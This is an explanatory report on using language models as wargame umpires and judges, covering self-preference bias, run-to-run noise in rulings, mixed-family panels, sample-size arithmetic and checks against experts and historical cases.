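In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) tested whether a judge favours work labelled with its own name. Their task is more like a wargame than most grading tasks are. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each chose security measures, within a budget, to stop an attacker from moving through a computer network. Four models from the same families then rated the plans on a six-step scale from "very bad" to "excellent".

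The judges first rated the plans without names. In a second round, each plan carried the name of a model that had not written it. For example, the Claude judge saw ChatGPT's plan labelled as Claude's. On average, the ChatGPT judge rated a plan 0.33 steps higher when it carried the judge's own name, and the Claude judge 0.11 higher. The Gemini judge rated such plans 0.26 steps lower and the Grok judge 0.19 lower. The average change over all 108 comparisons was zero.

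This is good evidence that these judges did not consistently reward plans that carried their own names, but it doesn't establish whether they favour their own work. When the plans had no names, Gemini and Grok each rated their own plans slightly higher than the other models' plans. The judges saw only lists of security measures, so they had no prose style to recognize. If the small difference was a bias, it must have come from the choices in the plans, such as when a player and an umpire share an assumption about insurers.

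Another small check used the ultimatum game, a negotiation in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) asked three people and a GPT-4o judge whether players' reasoning matched their decisions and assigned beliefs, in 162 turns by GPT-4o and two other models. In the paper's account of this check, both the people and the judge gave GPT-4o's reasoning the highest scores, which suggests that the judge's high scores for its own model were deserved. But the abstract says that the human check found Llama 3.3 70B the most consistent. The judge's scores also correlated with the human ones at only 0.28, so the check is weak evidence either way.

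### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang and colleagues compare only answers that are about equally good. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, with the pair shown in both orders.

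A judge might choose its own answer for an ordinary reason, such as a liking for long answers. The measure of self-preference therefore subtracts a baseline:

self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer in both orders − share of pairs between two other models in which it chose a designated answer in both orders.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1 per cent of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4 per cent, which gives a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3 per cent, against a baseline of 42.2 per cent, which gives −22.9 points. Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed little preference either way.

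LongCat had the strongest self-preference of any model tested, even though it picked the better answer 87 per cent of the time when one was clearly better. Self-preference also differed between versions of the same model. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scored 2.4 points, and V3.2 scored 22.6. An umpire that passed a bias test may therefore need retesting after an update.

The method depends on two models to decide which answers are equally good. When Yang and colleagues had three experts sort some of the closest cases, the experts agreed with the models on 79.8 per cent of the pairs. The study also doesn't separate self-preference from family preference.

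It offers a remedy in which the judge compares the two answers on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins most of these five comparisons wins overall. For four models with a strong bias, this reduced self-preference by 31.5 per cent on average. Much of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70 per cent. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing did not reliably help, and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

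### A grid of players and umpires

A designer can test for family preference in a wargame by having several umpires rule on the same moves. One model from each family writes Blue's move in, say, 160 situations from earlier games, and human experts also write one for each situation. The designer removes all names and puts the moves in the same format. Every umpire then rules on every move in a fresh session. Ideally, each umpire rules on each move several times, and the designer averages the implied probabilities.

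The moves have to stay fixed, as in Epstein's replays, so that the players don't react to different rulings.

The table shows invented results for three model families. Each number is the average chance of success, in per cent, that an umpire gives to one group's moves.

| Who wrote the moves | Umpire A | Umpire B | Umpire C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 62 | 52 | 52 |
| Family B | 58 | 54 | 48 |
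| Family C | 54 | 44 | 44 |
| People | 56 | 46 | 46 |

Umpire A gives its own family 62 per cent, 10 points more than the other umpires do. But it also gives people's moves 10 points more than the others do, so it is generous to everybody and doesn't favour its family. Umpire B gives its own family 54 per cent, only 1 point above the other two umpires' average of 53. On people's moves, however, it is 5 points below their average of 51. Umpire B is a strict umpire that makes an exception for its relatives, and its lift is

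1 − (−5) = 6 points.

Umpire C has no lift. Its odds are 5 points below the other umpires' average for its own family and for people alike.

The estimator from the four-family study didn't need this correction, because every judge there had the same amount of support to give out. Umpires that set odds can be generous or strict, and how much so can be measured from the odds they give to people's moves. Setting odds also avoids the problem with Llama's lift. Umpire B can favour its own family without lowering the odds for moves by A or C, so its bias doesn't make the other umpires look biased.

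A small test can easily miss a lift of 6 points. If the difference between umpires has a standard deviation of 15 points across moves, a test with 40 moves from each group has a margin of error of about 6.6 points either way. With 160 moves from each group, the margin falls to about 3.3 points, but the example above would then need 640 moves and 1,920 rulings, before any repeats.

To separate self-preference from family preference, the designer needs at least two models per family, one to write the moves and both to umpire them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that judges favoured their own model by 1.22 places and their own family by 1.27. The family figure includes the judge's own model, so this result doesn't show whether a judge favours other models in its family.

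The grid also can't show which umpire is right. Family B's moves may have a merit that only umpire B's rulings reflect. If outside experts who don't know which model wrote each move agree with those rulings, umpire B's apparent preference for its own family may be better judgement.

### Choosing an unrelated umpire

The simplest remedy is to use an umpire from a model family that isn't playing. This costs nothing extra, and the designer doesn't need to know how large the bias is.

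Relationships between models are not always obvious. One of the players in the ultimatum game was a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its own R1 model, so it is related to both families. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined judges that handle images as well as text, including several based on Qwen. When one of these Qwen-based models judged another, the judge favoured the other model in nine of 12 cases. Before choosing an umpire, a designer should therefore check which model it was built from and, if the developer discloses it, whose output it was trained on.

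An umpire from a different model family than the players may be worse at the job. If the only alternative to a related umpire is a small model that reverses half its verdicts when the order of presentation changes, the related one may do less harm.

### Hiding the author

Removing the players' names from the moves is easy and worthwhile even if models don't favour their own names, because other labels can also affect ratings. When Malacaria and Zhang labelled a deliberately poor security plan "optimal defender", its average rating rose from 1.76 to 3.44 on a six-step scale. A label such as "Blue (expert planner)" could similarly raise the rating of a move in a wargame.

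The text of a move can still reveal its author, or simply be familiar to the umpire. Having a third model rewrite every move in a neutral style might also remove this advantage. The rewriter will have its own style, but all the players' moves will share it. The survey in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* gives some reason to expect this to work, as it mentions a study in which judges showed self-preference when the prompt concerned style, but not when it concerned facts from supplied documents.

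A designer can check how much of the lift comes from wording by running the grid on both the original and the rewritten moves. If umpire B's lift falls from 6 points to 1, most of it came from the wording. If it stays at 6, umpire B probably gives higher ratings to the tactics that models in its family tend to choose, and rewording the moves won't remove that effect.

Yang and colleagues ask for several specific judgements, and this method could be adapted too. An umpire might judge separately whether the insurer has the position log, whether it would publish the log, and whether the minister would respond. The grid can also measure whether this reduces the bias.

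### Mixing families on a panel

A panel of umpires from different model families dilutes the bias of each member. If one of four umpires gives 8 extra points to a move by a model from its own family, the average ruling rises by 2 points. The median is the midpoint of the two middle rulings, so it rises by 0 to 4 points, depending on where the biased ruling falls among the others.

The designer still has to compare the panel with the list of players. Epstein's panel has one model each from Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. If Claude played against Gemini, each player would have one judge from its own family, and their advantages might roughly cancel out. If Claude played against GPT, only Claude would have one. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel containing all four families with panels in which one judge came from the same family as one of the two candidates, and 18.5 per cent of the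 results were different. Some of that difference would appear after any change of judges, but the comparison shows that a panel's membership can decide a close contest.

A stricter rule excludes any umpire from the same model family as a player for the whole game, not just for that player's moves. Otherwise, different panels would judge different players, and one panel might score more leniently than another.

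Mixing families can't remove errors that the families share. Suppose *n* umpires make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two correlate at *r*. Their average is then only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent umpires. With four umpires and a correlation of 0.5, this is 4 / 2.5 = 1.6. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kohli with the title *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. By this formula, nine umpires would be worth two if their errors correlated at about 0.44.

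Malacaria and Zhang found a shared error of this kind. In one scenario, criminals steal payment-card data from a shop's tills. When the four judges, each from a different developer, gave numerical scores, they consistently put Gemini's plan first. It relied on encrypting card data from the till onwards, which security professionals widely recommend but which covered the attack routes in this scenario less well than other measures would have. The researchers discovered the mistake only because they had a separate mathematical model of the attack to compare the plans with.

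## Measuring how far rulings change when the game is repeated

Suppose a ministry plays the seized-ship game twice with the same umpire and the same dice rolls. In the first game, Blue's private offer succeeds and the ship returns home. In the second, Blue writes the same offer, but the umpire sets lower odds and the same roll fails. Before the ministry credits or blames anyone for the difference, it needs to know how often its umpire changes a ruling when nothing in the game has changed.

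The wargame figures below come from Epstein's replay of 378 logged moves from nine games. The other experiments measured how models grade answers.

### Where the variation comes from

Some variation comes from sampling, and setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all of it. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 16 model judges compare the same pairs of answers three to five times at temperature zero. The judges' consistency averaged 0.943 on one collection of answers and 0.911 on a harder one, where 1 means a judge always repeats its verdict.

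The model may also change between runs. Norman and colleagues warn that providers update the models behind their services, sometimes without notice. Epstein repeated the rulings six weeks after the first run, used a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro that can change at any time, and recorded no exact version numbers. Some of the apparent inconsistency in the rulings could therefore come from slight changes to the model.

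The harness can have a large effect on how consistently a model repeats its judgements. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate the coherence of summaries from one to five, then asked again in exactly the same words. The model repeated 99.8 per cent of its ratings when called directly, but only 68.4 per cent inside an agent harness that sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over temperature. For judging whether statements were true, the figure fell from 100 to 91 per cent. The test covers one model and one harness, and it doesn't show which feature of the harness was responsible, but it is a good reason to test an umpire in the harness that will run the game.

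Rulings also vary with the designer's choice of model and adjudication method. These choices matter when another team repeats a published game with a newer model or gives the umpire more freedom.

A live game adds one more source, because players react to a changed outcome and the two games drift apart.

### How often the same umpire changes an outcome

The noise floor is the share of outcomes that change when an umpire rules on the same moves again with the same dice rolls. Epstein measured it for two umpires, each ruling with the rulebook's difficulty as a starting point (the semi-rigid method) and without it (the free method).

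| Umpire | Method | Noise floor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, in an agent harness | Semi-rigid | 2.9% | 1.3 to 4.9% |
| Opus 5, in an agent harness | Free | 15.9% | 12.6 to 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, called directly | Semi-rigid | 6.1% | 3.7 to 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, called directly | Free | 13.5% | 10.8 to 16.4% |

The free method raised the floor by 13.0 points for Opus and 7.4 for Gemini, and both increases are clearly above zero. Both methods give the model the same information, so the extra noise comes from letting it set the difficulty. Opus changed more outcomes under the free method in all nine games, while Gemini did so in six and tied in the other three.

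Epstein expected a rulebook figure to make the umpire's rulings more consistent, and the experiment measured how much it did. The results don't fit the explanation that a semi-rigid umpire simply copies the rulebook, because Gemini kept the rulebook's difficulty far more often than Opus did, yet Opus's rulings were more repeatable.

A changed ruling doesn't always change the outcome. Suppose the umpire gives Blue's offer a 45 per cent chance the first time and 70 per cent the second. On a 20-sided die, the offer succeeds on a 12 or more under the first ruling and on a 7 or more under the second. Only the five rolls from 7 to 11 give different outcomes, which is 25 per cent of rolls, the same as the gap between the two odds. Averaged over all possible rolls, the share of changed outcomes therefore equals the average gap between the implied probabilities. Designers can calculate this share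 from the logged odds, which gives a steadier estimate than counting changes on one set of rolls. Epstein's figures roughly agree with this rule. Changing the model under the free method moved the implied probability by 20.4 points on average and changed 17.5 per cent of outcomes.

### Comparing two umpires against their own noise

When Opus 5 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro under the semi-rigid method, 7.7 per cent of outcomes changed. Some of these would have changed if Gemini had ruled again, so the designer has to know how often outcomes change when the same model rules twice.

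Take one move with its logged roll. Umpire A lets it succeed in a share *a* of its runs, and umpire B in a share *b*. Then

P(A contradicts itself) = 2*a*(1 − *a*),

P(B contradicts itself) = 2*b*(1 − *b*),

P(A and B disagree) = *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*).

Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

excess = (*a* − *b*)².

If the two umpires are equally likely to pass the move, their disagreement rate equals the mean of their noise floors, so the excess is zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for the effect of rewording a judge's instructions.

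Epstein compares every change of umpire with this mean, calculated on the moves that all the runs share.

| Change | Outcomes changed | Expected from noise | Excess in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, semi-rigid | 7.7% | 4.4% | 3.3 (0.5 to 6.1) |
| Opus 5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, free | 17.5% | 14.7% | 2.8 (−0.5 to 5.9) |
| Free for semi-rigid, Opus 5 | 13.8% | 9.4% | 4.4 (1.6 to 7.3) |
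| Free for semi-rigid, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7% | 9.8% | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.5) |

After subtracting the expected noise, the effect of the choice of model is about 3 points under either method. Without that correction, the effect would seem more than twice as large under the free method as under the other. Running the same free umpire a second time changes nearly as many outcomes as switching to another developer's model.

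An excess of 3 points can come from larger differences between the two umpires, because it is the average squared difference in their chances of passing a move. The umpires might always disagree on 3 moves in 100 and otherwise match, or their chances of passing each move might differ by about 17 points (0.17² ≈ 0.03). A designer has to look at the individual moves to find out which is the case.

The rulebook always gives the same ruling, so when a model is compared with it, the expected noise is half the model's noise floor. Under the free method, Opus differed from the rulebook on 12.4 per cent of outcomes, and noise accounts for 7.9 of those percentage points.

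Epstein also ran Opus 5 in the agent harness and through direct calls. Between the two, 5.0 per cent of outcomes changed under the semi-rigid method and 14.6 per cent under the free one. Repeat runs in the agent harness gave noise floors of 2.9 and 15.9 per cent, but Epstein did not repeat the direct calls, so these results can't separate an effect of the harness from noise. The harness did change how the free umpire wrote its rulings. Opus set an average difficulty of 11.68 and a modifier of 7.24 in the agent harness, against 7.42 and 2.72 when called directly. The higher difficulty and larger bonus nearly cancelled out, so the average chance of success differed by only 2.5 percentage points.

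### Why nine games are too few

The 378 moves in the sample aren't independent. Moves in the same game share a scenario and a standard of evidence, and the umpire reads its earlier rulings before making each new one. Many of the same written moves also recur in other games with different dice. Epstein therefore treats the game as the unit of analysis. The intervals in the tables show how much the result varies across 10,000 random draws of nine games from the nine, with repeats allowed.

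This method can give intervals that are too narrow when there are so few games. A stricter check, which leaves out one game at a time, put the effect of changing the model between −0.2 and 6.8 points under the semi-rigid method and between −1.2 and 6.8 under the free one. The best estimate is still about 3 points, but both intervals include zero, and the data are as consistent with no real difference between the models as with a difference of about 6 points.

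The noise floors are also limited because they come from one exercise on one engine, in an experiment that was not peer reviewed and in which Epstein tested his own consultancy's system. The engine isn't public, although the logs are available on request. Epstein ran the models at their providers' default settings, which he did not record, so the floors measure the noise an ordinary user would get, not the least noise the models can produce.

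Epstein also started each Opus repeat twice by mistake. That gave three runs to compare, and under the free method the pairs disagreed on 14.3 to 17.0 per cent of outcomes. But the two repeats saw some of each other's rulings, so they weren't fully independent. This is no reason to doubt that the free method is noisier, since the gap is large and appears with both models, but the exact percentages may well differ in another game.

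### Equal totals from different moves

Epstein's panel of four models changed the outcomes of 40 of the 378 moves, but the number of successes rose by only 8, from 271 under the rulebook to 279 under the panel. So 24 failures must have become successes, and 16 successes must have become failures. A designer who checked the new umpire only by comparing how many moves succeeded would have missed most of these changes.

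The same happened with every other umpire. Gemini under the free method changed the total most, with 20 fewer successes, but 44 individual outcomes changed. Some of these changes are ordinary noise. We don't know how many are noise for the panel, because Epstein ran it only once.

Grading shows the same pattern. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, had a model judge score three models' answers to 9,045 questions five times. The total scores moved by at most 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 10 to 14 per cent of the individual answers did not get the same score every time.

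In a wargame, it usually matters which moves succeed, whereas a stable total may be all that matters to someone ranking models on thousands of questions. If the private offer fails and a naval blockade works, the ministry learns something quite different than if the offer works and the blockade fails, although each game has one success.

### Warning signs that did not work

An umpire that could flag its own doubtful rulings would save a lot of work. Epstein tested two ways of doing this with the panel, and neither worked.

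Epstein predicted that a wide spread between the panel's most and least generous members would mark the hard cases, where outcomes change more often. The outcome changed for 9.1 per cent of moves with a spread under 15 points, 10.9 per cent with a spread of 15 to 35, and 10.5 per cent with a wider one. The correlation between spread and change was practically zero, at 0.02.

The changes in the three groups add up to the panel's 40 departures from the rulebook, so the test shows only that spread doesn't predict when the panel will overrule the rulebook. Someone repeating a game wants to know whether a divided panel would rule differently if asked again, and to find that out the designer would have to run the panel twice.

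The other warning sign was an explicit "not sure". Epstein counted any ruling with a stated confidence below 0.4 as an abstention, but the lowest confidence in the panel members' 1,511 rulings was 0.56, and the average was 0.76. But two of the four members, Opus and Gemini, changed about one outcome in seven when they ruled again under the same method. If a model doesn't express doubt, that is therefore poor evidence that it would rule the same way again. Epstein suggests testing whether a prompt that forces the model to consider abstaining would produce useful information or only compliance.

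Repeating the ruling is a more direct test of uncertainty than asking the model for its confidence. If the same question produces answers of 30, 65 and 45 per cent, the ruling is uncertain even if the model's stated confidence is high.

### Independent evidence from grading

Studies of grading confirm that model judges often change their verdicts, and that how often they do so depends heavily on the model and the task. Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models from 2026, which repeated between 90.7 and 98.2 per cent of their verdicts on open-ended user questions and at least 97.4 per cent on questions with a definite answer. Wargame moves are more like the open-ended questions. Bellibatlu and colleagues found a wider range, from 63 to 100 per cent, among 25 judges on four tasks. Many of the lowest figures were on the task that asked for a rating from one to five.

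An average rate of change can hide large differences between cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small, older OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for that pair. But the verdict never changed for around three in ten pairs, while for 28 per cent of pairs, more than a fifth of the verdicts went against the majority. The order of the answers varied at random between runs, which caused some of these changes.

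If wargame rulings follow the same pattern, most moves will get a stable ruling, and the rulings on a few will be close to a coin toss. A designer should therefore find out which moves are unstable, and whether the result of the game depends on any of them.

Noise also matters more when somebody uses the scores to pick a winner. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) describes a judge that scored eight versions of each of 39 tables three times. All three scores matched in 68.6 per cent of cases, but the top-scoring version or versions were the same all three times for only 16 of the 39 tables. Similarly, if a ministry has an umpire score eight plans once and adopts the top-scoring one, a second scoring might favour a different plan.

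Clear rules seem to make rulings more consistent. In *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models comply with the norms of research integrity, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 applied the same decision rules and agreed on 96.3 per cent of decisions. Agreement fell to 92.4 per cent for requests with a hidden purpose. Because these figures compare two different judges, the disagreement includes both real differences between the models and random variation in each model's decisions.

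A model's rulings can be highly repeatable and still be poor. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability (0.992) but also the strongest tendency to favour answers based on their position.

### What a low noise floor does to a whole game

A noise floor of 2.9 per cent can matter over a whole game because a game contains many rulings. The following illustration, which is not a result from Epstein's paper, assumes a game of 42 rulings, as in Epstein's exercise, in which each outcome has the same chance of changing, independently of the others. If the noise floor is *f*, the chance that a repeat leaves every outcome unchanged is (1 − *f*)⁴².

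| Umpire and method | Noise floor | Changed outcomes per game, on average | Chance that no outcome changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, semi-rigid | 2.9% | 1.2 | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, semi-rigid | 6.1% | 2.6 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, free | 13.5% | 5.7 | 0.2% |
| Opus 5, free | 15.9% | 6.7 | 0.07% |

Even the most consistent umpire would reproduce the full list of outcomes in fewer than a third of repeats. An umpire using the free method would almost never do so.

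The assumption of independence is doubtful, because each umpire reads its own earlier rulings. If it rules on the first turn that the investigators are credible, it may favour them for the rest of the game. Changes would then cluster, so more games would have no changes and others would have many.

In a live game, the first changed outcome matters most. Epstein's exercise has seven moves a turn. On the same assumptions, a semi-rigid Opus umpire would leave every first-turn outcome unchanged in 81 per cent of repeats, and a free one would do so in only 30 per cent. In the other 70 per cent of the free umpire's repeats, the players would begin the second turn in a different situation.

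The two games may still end the same way, because players can make up for an early failure. To find out how often this happens, the designer also has to repeat whole games.

### Separating the dice from the noise

The designer wants the variation that comes from the dice, but does not want the odds themselves to depend on when somebody asked.

The spread of results can't reveal this problem. Suppose one umpire always gives the offer a 57.5 per cent chance, while another gives it 45 per cent in half of its games and 70 per cent in the rest. Over many games, the offer succeeds equally often under both umpires. For a single move, the variance of the outcome splits into two parts:

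total variance = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*,

where *p* is the chance that the umpire gives the move. For the second umpire, this is 0.229 from the dice plus 0.016 from the changing odds. The total is about 0.244, the same as the first umpire produces with dice alone. Only a comparison of the logged odds tells them apart.

Random variation in rulings does the most harm when each player has only one game. An instructor who grades two officers by their results may reward the one who happened to get better odds for the same offer.

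One remedy is to ask the umpire for several rulings and use the median. With an odd number of rulings, a move succeeds under the median exactly when it succeeds under most of them. If a move would succeed on its roll in 90 per cent of single rulings, two single rulings would disagree 18 per cent of the time, but two medians of five would disagree less than 2 per cent of the time. If the move would succeed in only half of single rulings, two medians would still disagree half the time. In Yagubyan's experiment, it took an average of 11 verdicts for the majority to match the 50-run majority with 95 per cent probability.

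If the designer wants the game to explore different assumptions, it is better for the software to set them at random before the game. It could, for example, decide whether the minister controls the coastguard, record the answer in the ledger and give it to the umpire. The designer then chooses the odds, and an analyst can check them.

### A procedure for repeating the game

The work begins with logging, because nobody can repeat a ruling without knowing what produced it. For each ruling, the software should save:

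- the complete prompt, including the earlier rulings that the umpire saw
- the raw reply, and any failed attempts
- the model's exact version, the date, and all the settings of the harness
- the difficulty, modifier, implied probability, roll and outcome.

Epstein's experience shows why the complete prompt matters. The recorded prompt sizes differed between some runs, and Epstein has not found the reason.

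The designer next has the umpire rule on the fixed moves again, changing nothing else. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs, with caching switched off so that the service doesn't return a stored answer. The designer can do two runs on the same day and another a month later. If the later run differs from the first two more than they differ from each other, the provider may have changed the model.

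The designer also has to decide which earlier rulings to give the umpire. Giving it the original game's rulings each time isolates the noise in each ruling. If the designer instead gives it the rulings it has made in the current repeat, as Epstein did, the measured variation also includes the way one changed ruling can affect the next.

Once the noise floor is known, the designer can change the model, the method or the harness, one at a time, and compare the resulting difference in rulings with the mean of the two versions' noise floors. This requires a repeat run of each version. Epstein's comparison of harnesses, for example, remains unresolved because it lacks a repeat run of Opus called directly.

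The next step is to repeat whole games. When models play all the sides, the software can run many games overnight. Some should reuse the original dice rolls, with each roll tied to a role and a turn so that a skipped move doesn't shift all the later rolls. Differences among these games come from the umpire's rulings and the players' moves. Games with new rolls then show the full range of results. Human players remember the first game, so each repeat needs a new group, and differences between the groups will add to the spread of results.

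The number of games depends on the difference that the designer needs to detect. Suppose Blue recovers the ship in a share *p* of games under one plan and *q* under another. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each plan needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

games. To tell 50 per cent from 70 takes about 90 games per plan, and to tell 50 from 60 takes about 385. Telling 50 from 55 takes about 1,560, which is possible with models but hopeless with people.

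The same reasoning applies to comparisons between umpires. By the calculation Bellibatlu and colleagues use, a study can reliably detect a difference of about 2.8 times its standard error. They found that 36 of their 87 usable results were smaller than this, and they treat those as uninformative rather than as evidence of no effect. When Epstein changed the model under the semi-rigid method, the interval for the effect implies a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a study of nine games could reliably detect a difference of about 4 points. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take about 16 games, if new games vary as much as these did.

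Measuring the noise floor also takes more than one game. If the true floor is 10 per cent, repeating 42 moves once gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, even if the moves are independent. With 378 moves, the margin falls to about 3 points.

How precisely rulings must be measured depends on how close the plans are in quality. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of models for German public administration, scored the same answers ten times using an older model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge. The variation between scorings was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking. A ministry can rule out a hopeless plan after a few games but may need hundreds to choose between two good ones.

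## Checking rulings against experts, history and forecasts

Replaying the seized-ship game can show a ministry, to within a percentage point, how much its umpire's rulings vary, but not whether the odds are accurate. If the umpire gives Blue's private offer a 70 per cent chance of success, the ministry has no real result to compare that with, because nobody has ever made this offer to this minister. Even if a real government made the offer next month and the minister refused, that would not prove the umpire wrong, because a move with a 70 per cent chance of success fails three times in ten.

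Wargamers have no agreed substitute for a known correct answer. Rubel (2019) writes in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that the field has no accepted criteria for telling whether a game is fatally flawed, and that organizational politics too often decides whether a prominent game counts as a success.

How much a designer can check depends on the move. Slides by Mouat (2025) list several sources for the odds, such as a marksman's record, weapon trials and historical analysis, but they describe politics, morale, influence and cyber operations as "unmeasurable". Burns, Berbrick and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *War Gaming Research Forum*, the record of a Naval War College meeting on adjudication. Umpires can rule on combat fairly easily, but they have few rules or tables for how an information campaign affects public opinion. Free-form moves often involve these effects that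 are harder to measure.

Some wargamers think checking the odds misses the point. Pete Pellegrino told the same forum that if you focus on the umpire's output rather than the players' decisions, you've "got your eye on the wrong ball". This is a good reason not to read a game's result as a prediction. But each ruling creates the situation in which players make their next decision, so bad odds affect those decisions too.

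### Blind comparison with human umpires

A designer can check the model's rulings by asking experts to rule on the same moves. The comparison means little unless the designer also knows how closely the experts agree with each other. An average difference of 15 percentage points between the model's probabilities and an expert's is poor if two experts differ by 5 points, but very good if they differ by 25.

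No study with a documented method seems to have measured how much human wargame umpires agree. The only available figure comes from a preprint, discussed below, that doesn't explain how it was obtained. Evidence from other tasks suggests that agreement may be modest. In the four-family study of model judges, for example, the two human annotators agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs.

A designer can measure how closely experts agree with each other and with the model at the same time. Three or more experts receive a random sample of logged moves, along with the same information the model had, and set odds separately without seeing the model's rulings. The designer then compares the average gap between two experts' odds with the average gap between an expert's odds and the model's. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) advises against letting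 a game's sponsor or main stakeholders act as umpires, and the same rule makes sense for experts who check an umpire's rulings.

A small gap between the model's odds and the experts' can be misleading. If one expert gives a move a 20 per cent chance of success and another gives it 80, they are 60 points apart, but a model that answers 50 for every move is only 30 points from each. The designer should therefore also check whether the model's odds rise and fall with the experts' from move to move.

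Epstein plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the logged moves without seeing the models' rulings, but has not yet done so. The comparison could help explain why every umpire in the experiment, including the rulebook, gave moves better odds than the players had claimed. It would show only whether the models agree with two wargamers, so Epstein overstates its value by calling it the only test of which rulings are right. It would also be imprecise, since 80 per cent agreement between a model and an expert on the outcomes of 40 moves would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

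For some moves, the other players are a better source than outside experts. When Blue sends a warship to signal resolve, the umpire has to judge how Red interprets the signal. Burns and colleagues report that players on the other side often misread or miss signals that the sender thought were obvious, and suggest surveying both sides after each move. Survey questions can suggest options that players hadn't considered, so an open question such as "What did you make of Blue's move?" is safer than a list of answers.

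### The claim of near-human agreement

A January 2026 preprint, *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali, 2026), appears to have compared a model with human umpires already. It describes SANDKASTEN-I, a model built for wargames, and tests it against three human umpires on 500 rulings from 25 historical wargames. It reports agreement of 0.87, 0.91 and 0.89 between the model and the umpires, and of 0.84 to 0.92 among the umpires themselves. If these figures were reliable, they would be the best evidence so far that a model can rule as experts do.

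The preprint doesn't specify whether each ruling it compared was a verdict of success or failure, a level of losses or a set of odds. It also doesn't specify whether the three people made new rulings or had umpired the original games, or whether they had seen the model's answers.

The statistic raises another problem. Imanov and colleagues name it as Fleiss' kappa, which belongs to a family of measures that discount the agreement two umpires would reach by chance:

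kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two umpires each let 80 per cent of moves succeed. By chance they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of outcomes. To reach a kappa of 0.89, they would have to agree on about 96 per cent. Imanov and colleagues restate their average kappa as "89 percent" reliability, which readers may mistake for the share of matching rulings. Fleiss' kappa normally gives one figure for a whole group of umpires, so the separate figures for each human suggest a different statistic, perhaps Cohen's kappa, which compares two raters. The statistic may only be mislabelled, but nobody can recalculate the result to check.

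Epstein's repeat runs help show how high 0.89 is. By the formula, two runs of Opus 5 have a kappa of about 0.93 under the semi-rigid method, but only about 0.59 under the free method. The two free runs thus agreed with each other far less than SANDKASTEN-I supposedly agreed with three people. The 0.89 is easier to believe if fixed rules determined much of each ruling, and Imanov and colleagues do describe their model as combining rules with learned judgement. In that case, we could learn little from the result about free-form moves.

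Other researchers can't inspect the evidence because Imanov and colleagues withhold the training data and the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and print none of the 500 test rulings. They trained the model on 2,847 wargame transcripts and 45,000 expert rulings, but don't say that they kept the test rulings out of that material. If the test rulings were in it, the model may have repeated answers it had learned. The figures, including the one for agreement between humans, are unverified.

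### Scoring a decision is a different job

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better-documented comparison with experts. Nine models wrote a course of action for each of 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945. Three other runs of leading models then scored these decisions against checklists written by military lawyers, for example on whether the plan protected civilians and chose suitable targets. These model judges did less than an umpire does, because they did not decide whether an attack succeeded or how the enemy responded.

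Li and colleagues compared five models' legal verdicts with those of human experts on 27 scenarios. On average, the models agreed with the experts in 88.9 per cent of cases (24 of 27) with the checklist and 71.1 per cent (about 19) without it. With the checklist, they wrongly ruled 6.2 per cent of lawful decisions unlawful, compared with 20 per cent without it. The sample is small, but all five models did better with the checklist.

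An umpire could also use a checklist, which might cover whether the insurer has the position log, whether the minister has the authority to make a deal, and whether anyone has made a similar deal before. But nobody can list in advance what makes an invented minister accept an offer, the way a lawyer can list what makes a strike on a hospital unlawful. High agreement on legal questions like that one is therefore weak evidence about questions like whether the minister accepts.

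### Replaying cases from history

A designer can test the umpire on past decisions whose results are known. The designer describes a historical crisis up to the moment of a decision, submits the decision as a move, and asks the umpire for the odds of success. One case shows very little, because it has only one outcome. Over many cases, about 70 per cent of the moves to which the umpire gave odds of about 70 per cent should have succeeded.

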